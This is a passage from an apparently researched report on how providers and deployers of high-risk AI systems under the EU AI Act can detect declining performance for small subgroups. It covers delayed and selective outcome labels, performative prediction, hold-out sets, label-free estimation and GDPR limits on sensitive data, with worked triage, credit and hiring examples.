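Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil the deployer's monitoring obligation by complying with those rules. They keep their logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. This avoids duplicate work for banks, whose supervisors already examine how they control their models. But read literally, the exemption extends beyond credit scoring to recruitment software that a bank buys from an outside company, and that company might then get less feedback from the bank than from other employers. It is also unclear whether "the monitoring obligation" includes the duty to inform the provider, which is in the same subparagraph.

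A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. Governance rules can replace most of its quality management system, but Article 17(4) excludes post-market monitoring from this relief. The bank has an advantage over the triage provider because it holds both the scores and the repayment records.

Police forces' duties to monitor and inform have the same exception for sensitive operational data as Article 72. The exception arguably does not cover a yearly count of wrong matches in each ethnic group, which is unlikely to jeopardise a prosecution, so the provider could still receive it. Forces that use face recognition on recorded images must also report annually on that use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. But these reports may combine several deployments, and the Act does not require them to include error rates or be sent to the provider.

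### Updating the fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers only Annex III systems, excluding those used in critical infrastructure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that many uses with comparable consequences for equality, such as managing employees, do not trigger the duty.

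Article 27 addresses subgroups more explicitly than Article 72. The deployer must identify the groups that the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and the measures it will take if harm occurs, including ways to complain. A public hospital could hardly complete this assessment for the triage system without considering patients who speak a minority language. But it is allowed to rely on an earlier assessment from a similar case, so it could copy a list of groups from a hospital with quite different patients.

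A deployer that "considers" that any of this information has changed must update it. A ten-point fall in sensitivity would change the risk of harm to the subgroup. But Article 27 sets no date for a review, so nothing in it would prompt a hospital that does not measure sensitivity again to consider whether the risk has changed. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of the assessment, but Article 27 does not require it to send them to the provider.

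Deployers will have to use a standard questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment once it is final, according to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is also looking for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems.

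### How hospitals monitor in practice

Nobody can yet observe how deployers comply with Article 26. Surveys of American hospitals, to which the Act does not generally apply, give some idea of what hospitals do without it. The US health department's office for technology policy (ASTP, 2025) reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, but only 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% did not know whether they did. 74% had evaluated at least some models for bias, and 57% had evaluated all or most.

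These figures are probably somewhat high. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through their chief information officer, and a single check after installation would count as evaluation. The survey also did not establish how many hospitals repeated their bias checks over time, which is necessary to detect a decline in one group. Results for 2023 varied with the measure. ASTP found that 80% had evaluated the accuracy of at least some models, while *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, a Fierce Healthcare article on a study in *Health Affairs*, reported that 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

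IHI, a US non-profit that works on healthcare quality, found that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews to monitor AI. It recommends that health systems at least set how often monitoring takes place, which metrics to report and in what format, and which results should lead to a formal re-evaluation. A European hospital could put the same points in its contract with a provider. In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers consider making vendors responsible for putting monitoring in place, as Article 72 does.

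Medium and large hospitals, and those that belong to a larger group, were more likely than others to report checking accuracy and bias locally. Small independent hospitals have the fewest cases from which to detect a decline, so they most need the provider to combine their data with data from other sites. If European hospitals follow the same pattern, these small hospitals will often be the least prepared to supply their data.

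## Finding out whether the system's outputs were right

Even a provider that receives every hospital's logs and patient records may lack outcome labels, the later facts that show whether each output was right. For many high-risk systems, these facts arrive late or exist only for some people. The output may also change the outcome, and sometimes the records contain only a rough substitute for the outcome that matters. Any of these problems can be worse for one group than for others, so the system's measured performance for that group may look stable while its true performance falls.

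### Outcomes that arrive late

The borrower in the earlier example defaulted about 16 months after getting the loan. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its outcome label the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make, and in clinical prediction it can last years. While a bank waits for defaults, it cannot confirm a decline and keeps lending based on the same scores.

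Checking earlier can give misleading results. Suppose the bank's system marks some approved loans as high-risk, and after 12 months the bank checks what share of defaulters the system had marked. Among seasonal workers, it had marked 80 of 100, and at first nobody in this group defaults after 12 months. Then benefit rules change, and 25 more seasonal workers from each year's borrowers default in the second year, after getting through the first on savings. The system had marked none of them. True sensitivity in the group falls to 64% (80 of 125), but the 12-month figure stays at 80%.

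The bank could use an earlier sign of trouble that is easy to record, such as a first missed payment. This assumes that missed payments lead to default equally often in every group. Seasonal workers, for example, might miss payments every winter and catch up every spring.

### Outcomes known only for some people

A bank cannot find out whether it was right to reject a loan applicant, because the applicant never gets a loan to repay or default on. Employers have the same problem because they see the job performance only of the candidates they hire (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the idea to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial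 only if a judge releases that defendant.

Selective labels can hide a decline completely. For example, a bank approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants who recently moved to the country, and 30 of the 600 default. Of the 400 it rejects, 100 would have repaid. Some years later, more newcomers have steady jobs, but the model still treats a short credit history as a bad sign, and 200 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The share of creditworthy newcomers whom the bank approves has dropped from 85% (570 of 670) to 74% (570 of 770), but the bank's records still show 600 loans and a 5% default rate.

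According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, earlier research on credit models found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. In the setting that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses, the model's score determines whose outcomes the bank sees, so updating the model changes the sample as well as the predictions. Default rates from before and after an update are therefore harder to compare, because they describe different groups of borrowers.

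### Outputs that change the outcome

When a triage flag works as intended, doctors treat the patient early and the patient does not deteriorate. In the records, the flag looks like a false alarm. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as a form of drift caused by the model's own deployment. Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" in 2020, but the worry is much older. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would influence the events it was meant to predict.

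The triage figures have so far left out the effect of treatment. Suppose instead that quick treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among flagged patients. Later, as more of the subgroup take the heart medicine, the model misses more of them, and the usual treatment also stops working in this group. The subgroup's monthly averages would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate without quick treatment | 25 | 25 |
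| Flagged among them | 21.25 | 18.75 |
| Flagged and deteriorated despite treatment | 10.6 | 18.75 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| True sensitivity | 85% | 75% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 74% | 75% |

Recorded sensitivity rises by one percentage point while true sensitivity falls by ten. The hospital might notice that deteriorations in the subgroup have risen from about 14 to 25 a month, but it would probably blame the treatment, since the model appears to perform as well as before.

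Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed. They warn that a hospital could abandon an effective model because its success makes it look inaccurate.

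The opposite error is also possible. If a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors therefore withhold intensive care, the deaths that follow appear to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after deployment. A model's performance figures could therefore be excellent for a group that receives less care because of its scores.

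### Records that stand in for the real outcome

Hiring software is supposed to predict job performance, but the employer's record of performance is usually a manager's rating. If managers misjudge one group, the error enters the labels. Suppose 60 of an employer's 100 part-time staff do good work, and both the software and the managers at first identify the right 60. Over several years, managers come to undervalue people who leave at three o'clock and give good ratings to only 45 of the 60. The provider retrains the software on these ratings, and it now predicts success for the same 45. Its predictions match the ratings as closely as before, but both now miss 15 capable people. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would contain the same error.

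The substitute is especially unreliable when the people who produce it have seen the system's output. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluated software that detects blood clots in the lungs by comparing its results with reports that radiologists wrote with the software running. If the software missed a clot and the radiologist, reassured, missed it too, the comparison would count the case as a correct negative.

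### Audit samples and expert review

The most direct remedy is to draw cases at random and have experts establish what happened, without seeing the system's score. For the hiring software, trained assessors could judge samples of employees' work without knowing who produced them. For triage, doctors could read the full patient record to decide whether the patient deteriorated, which could identify cases that the hospital's diagnosis codes miss.

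A simple random sample includes few records from a small subgroup. If the subgroup accounts for 500 of a month's 10,000 triage records, reviewers who read 500 records at random can expect 25 from the subgroup, and only one of those 25 patients to have deteriorated. A more efficient approach is to read all 500 of the subgroup's records and 500 of the other 9,500, counting each record from the larger group 19 times when calculating overall figures. At ten minutes a record, this would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time post. The number of cases a provider needs depends on the size of the decline it wants to detect.

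Hospitals struggle to get even much lighter reviews done. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work. It instead uses language models to extract the findings from their written reports, and a hospital can run such models on its own computers to protect patients' privacy. The embolism study also took its labels from reports this way and checked them against 500 cases that people had labelled. It warns of errors where a report is ambiguous or hedged. If notes on patients who speak a minority language are vaguer because nobody could interview them properly, automatic labels will be less accurate for that group. The study's samples of racial and ethnic minorities were also too small for firm conclusions.

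Statistical methods can make a small number of expert labels more useful. The approach in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones that have only the models' scores. In a test on American hospital data, compared with using labelled data alone, its errors in estimating subgroup performance were 5.3 times smaller for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times smaller for race and 2.4 times smaller for age. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for monitoring that needs few labels and has known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

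Expert review relies on the experts judging every group equally well. It also requires outsiders to read sensitive records, usually without asking the people concerned. And it cannot show what would have happened if the decision had been different. A loan officer who rereads a rejected application can offer a second opinion, but still does not know whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Deciding some cases without the score

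A bank can find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid by approving a few of them at random. If it lends to 20 of the 400 rejected newcomers and about half repay, it has strong evidence that it is turning away good customers. The rest default, which costs the bank money and leaves about ten people with debts they cannot pay. Restricting the experiment to applicants just below the threshold would reduce both harms, but the bank would learn nothing about those further below it.

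In medicine, the equivalent is a hold-out set, a random share of patients whose scores the software calculates but does not show to doctors. These patients' outcomes reflect ordinary care, so the provider can compare them with the hidden scores. This assumes that doctors treat these patients as they would if the system did not exist. Doctors who have worked with it for years may have come to make judgements similar to its outputs, or may read the absence of a flag as reassurance.

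A hold-out provides little data on small groups unless many patients go without flags. In the triage hospital, a 2% hold-out would cover 200 patients a month, including ten who would deteriorate without quick treatment. Only six such patients a year would come from the subgroup. Twenty hospitals of this size could together supply 120, but about 2,040 patients a year across all groups would not get a flag they needed. If quick treatment prevents half of such deteriorations, the hold-out would lead to about 1,000 preventable deteriorations a year. Limiting it to the subgroup would reduce that to about 50, all in the group that monitoring was supposed to protect.

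Supporters of hold-out sets reply that the alternatives may be worse. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that in many settings a model cannot be kept close to its best without one. Looking only at patients whom doctors chose not to treat after seeing the score is not enough, because those patients are not a random sample. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) accepts that hold-out sets may sometimes be the only viable way to update a model whose predictions change outcomes. But withholding the score must not expose patients to unacceptable risk, and where patients have not consented, their wellbeing has to come first. Ansari and colleagues add that the objection grows stronger once a tool is part of standard care. A permanent hold-out would be very hard to defend for a triage system that has been shown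 to save lives.

Withholding scores is much easier to justify before anyone relies on them. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients but staff do not see the results until the clinical team is satisfied with its performance. A provider could use this period to measure a baseline for each group while the scores cannot influence care. However, the trial cannot detect a decline that starts after launch, and it takes longer when the outcome is rare.

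A provider may also want to know whether its outputs affect outcomes at all before it pays for any of this. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test for this that uses a limited batch of cases, and suggests repeating it at intervals because the effect can appear and disappear.

### Linking records to registries

Some outcomes are recorded only in another organisation's database. In the triage example, flagged patients mostly stay in the hospital, which records any deterioration. Unflagged patients may go home, fall ill a week later and go to a different hospital. Suppose this happens to half of the missed cases in the subgroup, perhaps because many of its members live far away. After the decline, the hospital's own records would contain 18.75 flagged cases a month and about three missed ones, giving a sensitivity of 86% when the true figure is 75%. Linking the log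 to a regional admissions database or a register of deaths would add the other missed cases to the count.

Linking AI predictions to later clinical events does not expose anyone to a worse decision, so it has fewer ethical problems than a hold-out set. Its main drawbacks are the staff time and legal agreements it requires and the privacy risk of combining health records from several sources. IHI describes this linkage as resource-intensive, but also as the best way to find out whether a tool benefits patients.

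The method assumes that the registry is equally complete for every group and that the two databases match people correctly. A common reason for failed matches is that clerks transliterate the same name differently, which will happen more often with speakers of a minority language. If the analyst treats an unmatched patient as healthy, the group's missed cases again go uncounted. For loans, a credit register can show whether a rejected applicant repaid another lender, but only if another lender approved the applicant, and the interest rate may have been different.

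### Adjusting for decisions and treatment

When nobody can observe an outcome, analysts can try to calculate it. For loans, the usual method gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. If the bank approves one in four applicants with a certain record, each of those approved counts four times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that make exact answers possible. The first is that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded data are equally likely to repay, which fails if loan officers act on impressions they do not write down. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, which fails whenever software rejects everyone below a fixed score, because no approved applicants can then represent them. Approving a few applicants below that score at random would fix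 the second problem.

Differences between decision-makers can also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that when one officer rejects an applicant, a more lenient colleague might have approved them. This works best if applicants are assigned to officers almost at random, and it does not work if all the officers follow the same software.

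For treatment effects, Ansari and colleagues estimate how many bad outcomes the system has prevented and add them back. In terms of patient numbers, their formula for sensitivity amounts to:

sensitivity = 1 − (deteriorations among unflagged patients) ÷ (recorded deteriorations + deteriorations the system prevented)

If treatment prevents half of the flagged cases across the whole triage hospital, the records contain 287.5 deteriorations a month, 75 of them among unflagged patients. Calculated from these records alone, the system's sensitivity (the share of deteriorations it flags) would be 74%. Adding the 212.5 prevented cases brings the total to 500 and gives the correct sensitivity of 1 − 75/500, or 85%.

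The analyst has to know how well the treatment works in each group. In the subgroup after the decline, the records contain 25 deteriorations a month, 6.25 of them unflagged, and treatment no longer prevents any. An analyst who still assumed that treatment prevents half of the flagged cases would add 18.75 cases that never existed and calculate a sensitivity of 86%. The adjustment would hide a decline that the raw count of missed patients might have revealed. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on there being no unmeasured causes of both treatment and outcome, which nobody can test. The method also assumes that the system influences doctors only through its alerts.

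Another approach uses only patients who received no extra treatment, since the system did not alter their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this can be valid if treated and untreated patients with the same score have the same underlying risk, or if the difference in their risk stays constant over time. In their simulations, detection became much slower when doctors treated nearly everyone with a high score and the change mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained in the data. Doctors who sense that a model is failing may also begin to rely more on a risk factor that isn't recorded. When the simulated doctors did this at the moment performance fell, the chance of detecting the fall dropped by 30%.

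How quickly monitoring detects a change also depends on the measure used. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts readmission to hospital, after which doctors may schedule a follow-up appointment. Monitoring that ignored the effect of follow-up was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Partly randomising the appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up, but slowed it down when the change affected those who did not. Randomisation therefore does not guarantee earlier detection, even if a hospital accepts its ethical drawbacks.

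### Estimating performance without outcomes

A provider that has no outcomes can still estimate performance from the scores themselves. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, describe a method for doing this that rests on calibration. If the scores are calibrated, adding them up gives the expected number of true cases. With p as a person's score, and a system that flags everyone at 50% or above:

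estimated accuracy = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

estimated sensitivity = (sum of p over flagged cases) ÷ (sum of p over all cases)

If five patients have scores of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 10%, a system with a 50% threshold flags the first two. The chances that its five classifications are correct are 90%, 60%, 70%, 90% and 90%, so estimated accuracy is their average, 80%. The scores add up to 2.0 expected cases, of which 1.5 are among the flagged patients, so estimated sensitivity is 75%. For other thresholds, the accuracy formula uses p for flagged patients and 1 − p for the rest, and the sensitivity formula stays the same.

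A provider can calculate these estimates immediately and with little effort for any group it can identify, but neither formula uses actual outcomes. In the triage subgroup, the scores of flagged patients add up to 21.25 a month and those of all 500 patients to 25, so estimated sensitivity is 85%. Suppose the true risk of unflagged patients rises from an average of 0.9% to 1.6% while everyone's scores stay the same. Missed cases increase from 3.75 to about 7.1 a month, and true sensitivity falls to 75% (21.25 of 28.3). The estimate would stay at 85% however many cases the system missed, because the scores have not changed.

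Without labels, no formula can reliably estimate performance under concept shift, because the same inputs and scores are compatible with any new relationship between inputs and outcomes. Kivimäki and colleagues call performance in this case "fundamentally unidentifiable". In Solozobov's experiment on about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of label-free indicators detected every simulated drift that involved a change in the inputs, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

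Kivimäki and colleagues tested their method on eight data sets. On new cases from the same source as the training data, average errors were at most two percentage points. On cases from a different population, most errors in estimated accuracy were below four points, but the error for one data set, from an online tutoring system, was almost 32 points. Calibration error correlated closely with the error in estimated accuracy (0.96) but only weakly with the error in estimated sensitivity (0.20). A provider therefore cannot infer from good overall calibration that its sensitivity estimates are sound.

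*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for groups. The researchers trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays to which they had added white bars. The bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images, so the model learned to rely on them. When the researchers raised the share of test images that broke this pattern, the model performed worse. The label-free estimates of its performance also fell, but they stayed too high because the model was overconfident about these images. All the estimation methods did poorly when the researchers changed how common the disease was. An influenza season could cause the same problem in triage.

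Newer methods try to correct the scores before adding them up. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates them separately for each predicted class, which helps when one class is rare. A provider could do the same for subgroups, but it lacks the recent outcomes from each subgroup that this would require.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a more practical method for monitoring gradual change. The method's estimation error can grow steadily over time, so it tracks the uncertainty of its estimates and requests true labels for the most uncertain cases once that uncertainty passes a threshold. This could make expert review much cheaper. A provider should still choose some of the reviewed cases at random, because if the model is confidently wrong about patients on the heart medicine,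 their cases may never be among the most uncertain.

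## Knowing which group each person belongs to

To calculate sensitivity for speakers of a minority language, an analyst has to know which patients deteriorated and which of them speak the language. Even perfect outcome labels show only which patients deteriorated. Finding out who speaks the language can be harder, because EU law restricts the use of many characteristics on which people face discrimination.

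### Why organisations often lack the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. Four of the six characteristics that EU anti-discrimination directives protect are special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation (Van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). The other two, age and gender, are not, so separate figures for women or for people over 80 raise fewer legal problems. Language is not a special category either, but the ban extends to data that reveal ethnic origin, as a patient's mother tongue often does.

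A hospital records illnesses so that it can treat patients, but a bank or an employer usually has no reason to ask about ethnic origin or disability. A system can still disadvantage a group without using such data. Van Bekkum gives the example of software that looks for fraud among students who receive grants, using their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. Together these facts may act as a stand-in for ethnic origin, but the agency can find out only if it knows the ethnic origin of at least some students.

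The GDPR allows processing with a person's explicit consent, which must be freely given. Job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes that an employer generally cannot rely on consent to monitor its hiring software for discrimination.

People also have reasons not to want organisations to hold this information. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists data breaches, stigmatisation and abuse as risks. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, recounts how the Dutch tax authorities used nationality as a risk factor in software for detecting benefit fraud, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. After an experience like that, the people who would gain most from monitoring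 may be the least willing to say which group they belong to.

### What Article 4a permits

The AI Act has its own exception to the GDPR's ban. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus replaced the original version, Article 10(5), with a broader one, Article 4a. Under its first paragraph, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special categories of data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions in addition to the GDPR's usual rules:

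| Condition | Consequence for monitoring over several years |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Artificial records modelled on past patients cannot reveal a decline that began later |
| (b) Limits on re-use, state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Staff replace names with codes, but must still match each code to a later outcome |
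| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Every new analyst needs authorisation |
| (d) No transmission to other parties and no access by them | A hospital cannot send its patients' ethnic origin to the provider |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The first year's records may be gone by the third |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | The provider must justify further checks even if earlier ones found nothing |

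*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns these conditions into questions for providers of hiring software, such as whether an auditor could verify that the company had deleted the data.

The second paragraph of Article 4a gives the same permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems. It adds that this creates no obligation to look for bias. The triage hospital may therefore choose whether to use data on ethnic origin to check the system. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that Article 4a should apply from the AI Act's general date of application, so that providers can start checking for bias before the high-risk requirements take effect.

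The Commission's proposal for Article 4a required only that the processing be "necessary". Two EU data protection bodies objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported a wider exception in principle, because undetected bias can harm everyone a system later assesses, but they asked for strict necessity to be restored. They also warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether companies outside the high-risk rules had a duty to look for bias. The legislators restored the strict standard and stated that these companies had no such duty.

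Strict necessity comes from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Van Bekkum reads that case law as requiring a provider to define its purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works, such as using a sample of records rather than all of them. But the triage subgroup is so small that the provider could argue it needs every record from the subgroup and only a sample of the rest.

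The two bodies also stressed that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a. A provider could therefore face one authority that wants subgroup figures and another that doubts whether the provider needs the data to calculate them.

### Whether the permission covers systems in use

Providers may process the data only for bias detection and correction "in accordance with Article 10(2), points (f) and (g)". Those points cover training, validation and testing data sets, and Article 3(32) of the Act defines testing data as data used to evaluate a system before it goes on the market. On this reading, the triage provider could use data on ethnic origin to examine its training records, but not to check three years later whether the system had begun to miss more minority-language speakers.

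The drafting history supports this narrow reading. In the draft Act, the exception was meant to cover "bias monitoring, detection and correction", according to *Special category data and bias monitoring under the new EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The final Article 10(5) omitted monitoring, as does Article 4a. Van Bekkum argues that the omission was deliberate, because the legislators did not want providers to process sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life. He and colleagues, including the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, also read the original exception as limited to development. In their view, this leaves explicit consent as the only realistic basis for monitoring hiring software after sale. Deman finds a "regulatory gap" for emergent bias, which arises only when people use the system.

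The narrow reading fits the text better, though there are good reasons to want a wider permission. Point (f) specifically mentions outputs that influence future inputs, a problem mostly found in systems already in use. *It's complicated* (2025) points to Article 15(4), which requires providers to guard against such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that bias detection has to be ongoing for AI agents. Under the narrow reading, the triage provider may check recent patients' records for bias only if it retrains its model on them, which makes them training data.

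The permission for deployers seems to be wider. Paragraph 2 describes the biases it covers by their likely effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and discrimination, without referring to Article 10(2) or to data sets. He and colleagues thought the proposed version was also limited to development data, but the adopted wording contains no such limit. Such a limit would make the permission of little use to deployers, who mostly buy finished systems. On a literal reading, the hospital may use sensitive data to check the running system for bias, but the provider may not, even though it arguably has a duty to monitor subgroups.

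The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in 2026 that the guidelines would cover bias detection and could be final by the end of the year.

### Sharing and keeping the data

Even if the provider's permission extended to monitoring, condition (d) would stop the hospital from sending it data that the hospital processes under Article 4a. This protects patients, because someone could steal or misuse any extra copy. But most hospitals are too small to recognise a decline in the subgroup on their own. Van Bekkum considers the exception least useful where one provider serves many customers, and most practical where the same organisation builds and uses the system. The conditions apply only to processing that relies on Article 4a, so a hospital might be able to share data on illnesses under another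 law, such as national rules on the quality of care.

Condition (e) causes a different problem, because detecting a trend requires past data. Suppose the hospital sets a retention period of one year. In the third year it can calculate current sensitivity for the subgroup, but it can no longer check the individual records from the first year. Correcting a bias brings the deletion forward. If the provider retrains the model and restores sensitivity to 85%, the hospital must delete the data that showed the problem and collect new data to check whether the correction lasts. The hospital could not keep the old data for another use either. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers an employer that collects sensitive data to correct a bias in recruitment and then uses them for other purposes, and concludes that this would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

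The hospital could instead calculate the subgroup's figures every year, save them and delete the underlying records. It would then have only yearly totals, and could not use the records to answer questions that nobody had thought to ask at the time. If the hospital changed its form from "mother tongue" to "language spoken at home", the figures from before and after the change would also not be comparable, because the two questions define different groups. Ethnic categories are even less stable. Van Bekkum notes that their meaning varies between countries, and that there is no settled practice on whether people should classify themselves or an organisation should apply fixed criteria.

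### Sharing totals instead of records

Because the ban on transmission concerns personal data, hospitals could calculate totals locally and send only those to the provider. Each hospital would report how many patients in the subgroup deteriorated and how many of those the system had flagged. The provider could then add up the missed cases across all its hospitals without receiving patient records.

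This works legally only if the totals are anonymous, and small totals may not be. A report of one missed case in March among speakers of a particular language could identify the patient to anyone who knows the town. Organisations often withhold counts below a minimum, such as five. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would expect only four or five missed cases in the subgroup in a normal year, so it would often have to withhold even the yearly figure. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation, may help hospitals decide which totals they can release.

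Another protection, differential privacy, adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. He and colleagues point out that this makes results less reliable for small groups. In the original triage hospital, missed cases in the subgroup rise from 3.75 to 6.25 a month. Noise that typically changed each total by three cases would be larger than this increase of 2.5.

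### Calculating with data that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets two organisations calculate a joint total without showing each other their data. Suppose a trusted third party, such as a research centre, asks patients whether they belong to the subgroup and codes the answers as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each patient it picks a random number, sends the hospital the code plus that number, keeps the negative of the number and deletes the answer. For three patients whom the system failed to flag, the result might be:

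| | Answer (deleted) | Hospital holds | Third party holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 744 | −743 |
| Patient 2 | 0 | 318 | −318 |
| Patient 3 | 1 | 563 | −562 |
| Total | 2 | 1,625 | −1,623 |

The two organisations exchange only their totals, which add up to 2, so they learn that two of the three missed patients belong to the subgroup but not which two. If they broke the rules and compared their lists, they could recover every answer.

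He and colleagues designed a system of this kind for hiring. Applicants give consent to the third party rather than the employer, and only after they know whether they got the job, so they have less reason to feel pressured. The system also creates dummy values for those who decline, so the employer cannot see who took part.

The researchers tried the system on a large European job platform, where it processed about 1.78 million applications from some 690,000 people in 46 minutes. Building it took about five months of a data scientist's time. The trial shows that the calculations are practical on a large scale. However, it used only age and gender, which applicants had already given the platform, and the platform simulated the third party itself. It is still unknown whether applicants would tell an outside body their ethnic origin or disability.

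Any voluntary survey can mislead if people's willingness to answer is related to what happened to them. In the triage example, flagged patients mostly stay in hospital, where staff can easily reach them, while missed patients may have gone elsewhere or died. Suppose 60% of the flagged cases in the subgroup answer but only 20% of the missed ones. After the decline, the subgroup has 225 flagged and 75 missed cases a year, so 135 flagged and 15 missed patients answer. Sensitivity among those who answer is 90%, although the true figure is 75%. Before the decline, the same survey would have given 94%, so a ten-point fall would look like a four-point one. Asking everyone on arrival would avoid this distortion, but patients who urgently need care may not feel free to refuse.

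### Guessing membership from names and postcodes

If nobody has asked people which group they belong to, an analyst can guess from a proxy, such as a surname or postcode. This may still fall under the GDPR's ban, since a guess about someone's ethnic origin may count as sensitive data. The guesses are also sometimes wrong, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

Suppose the hospital classifies patients by surname. The method recognises 80% of the subgroup's members and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to the subgroup. In the year after the decline, the true cases divide as follows:

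| | True cases | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual subgroup | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| Actual others | 5,700 | 4,845 | 85% |
| Subgroup according to surname | 525 | 422 | 80.4% |
| Others according to surname | 5,475 | 4,648 | 84.9% |

The surname method classifies 94% of these patients correctly, yet the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.5. The subgroup is so small that even a 5% error among everyone else brings in 285 outsiders, more than the 240 members whom the method recognises. If the mistakes are unrelated to whether the system flagged a patient, the effect is:

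measured gap = true gap × (a − b)

Here a is the share of actual members among people the proxy places in the subgroup (240 of 525, or 45.7%), and b is their share among everyone else (60 of 5,475, or 1.1%). The result is 10 × 0.446, or about 4.5 points.

An analyst who knows a and b can divide the measured gap by 0.446 to recover the true one, but the division also more than doubles the effect of random variation. Estimating a and b requires a recent sample of patients whose membership is known. If marriages and migration spread the surnames until the method wrongly included 10% of outsiders, the measured gap would fall to 2.8 points, and the hospital might conclude that the system had become fairer.

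Mistakes in assigning people to groups can also be related to how well the system works for them. Surnames might mostly identify recent immigrants, for whom the system may work worse than for the rest of the subgroup. The measured gap could then be too large. Postcodes have similar problems. Van Bekkum warns that public statistics on ethnic origin by postcode describe the general population, which may differ from the people a system assesses.

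### Combined characteristics

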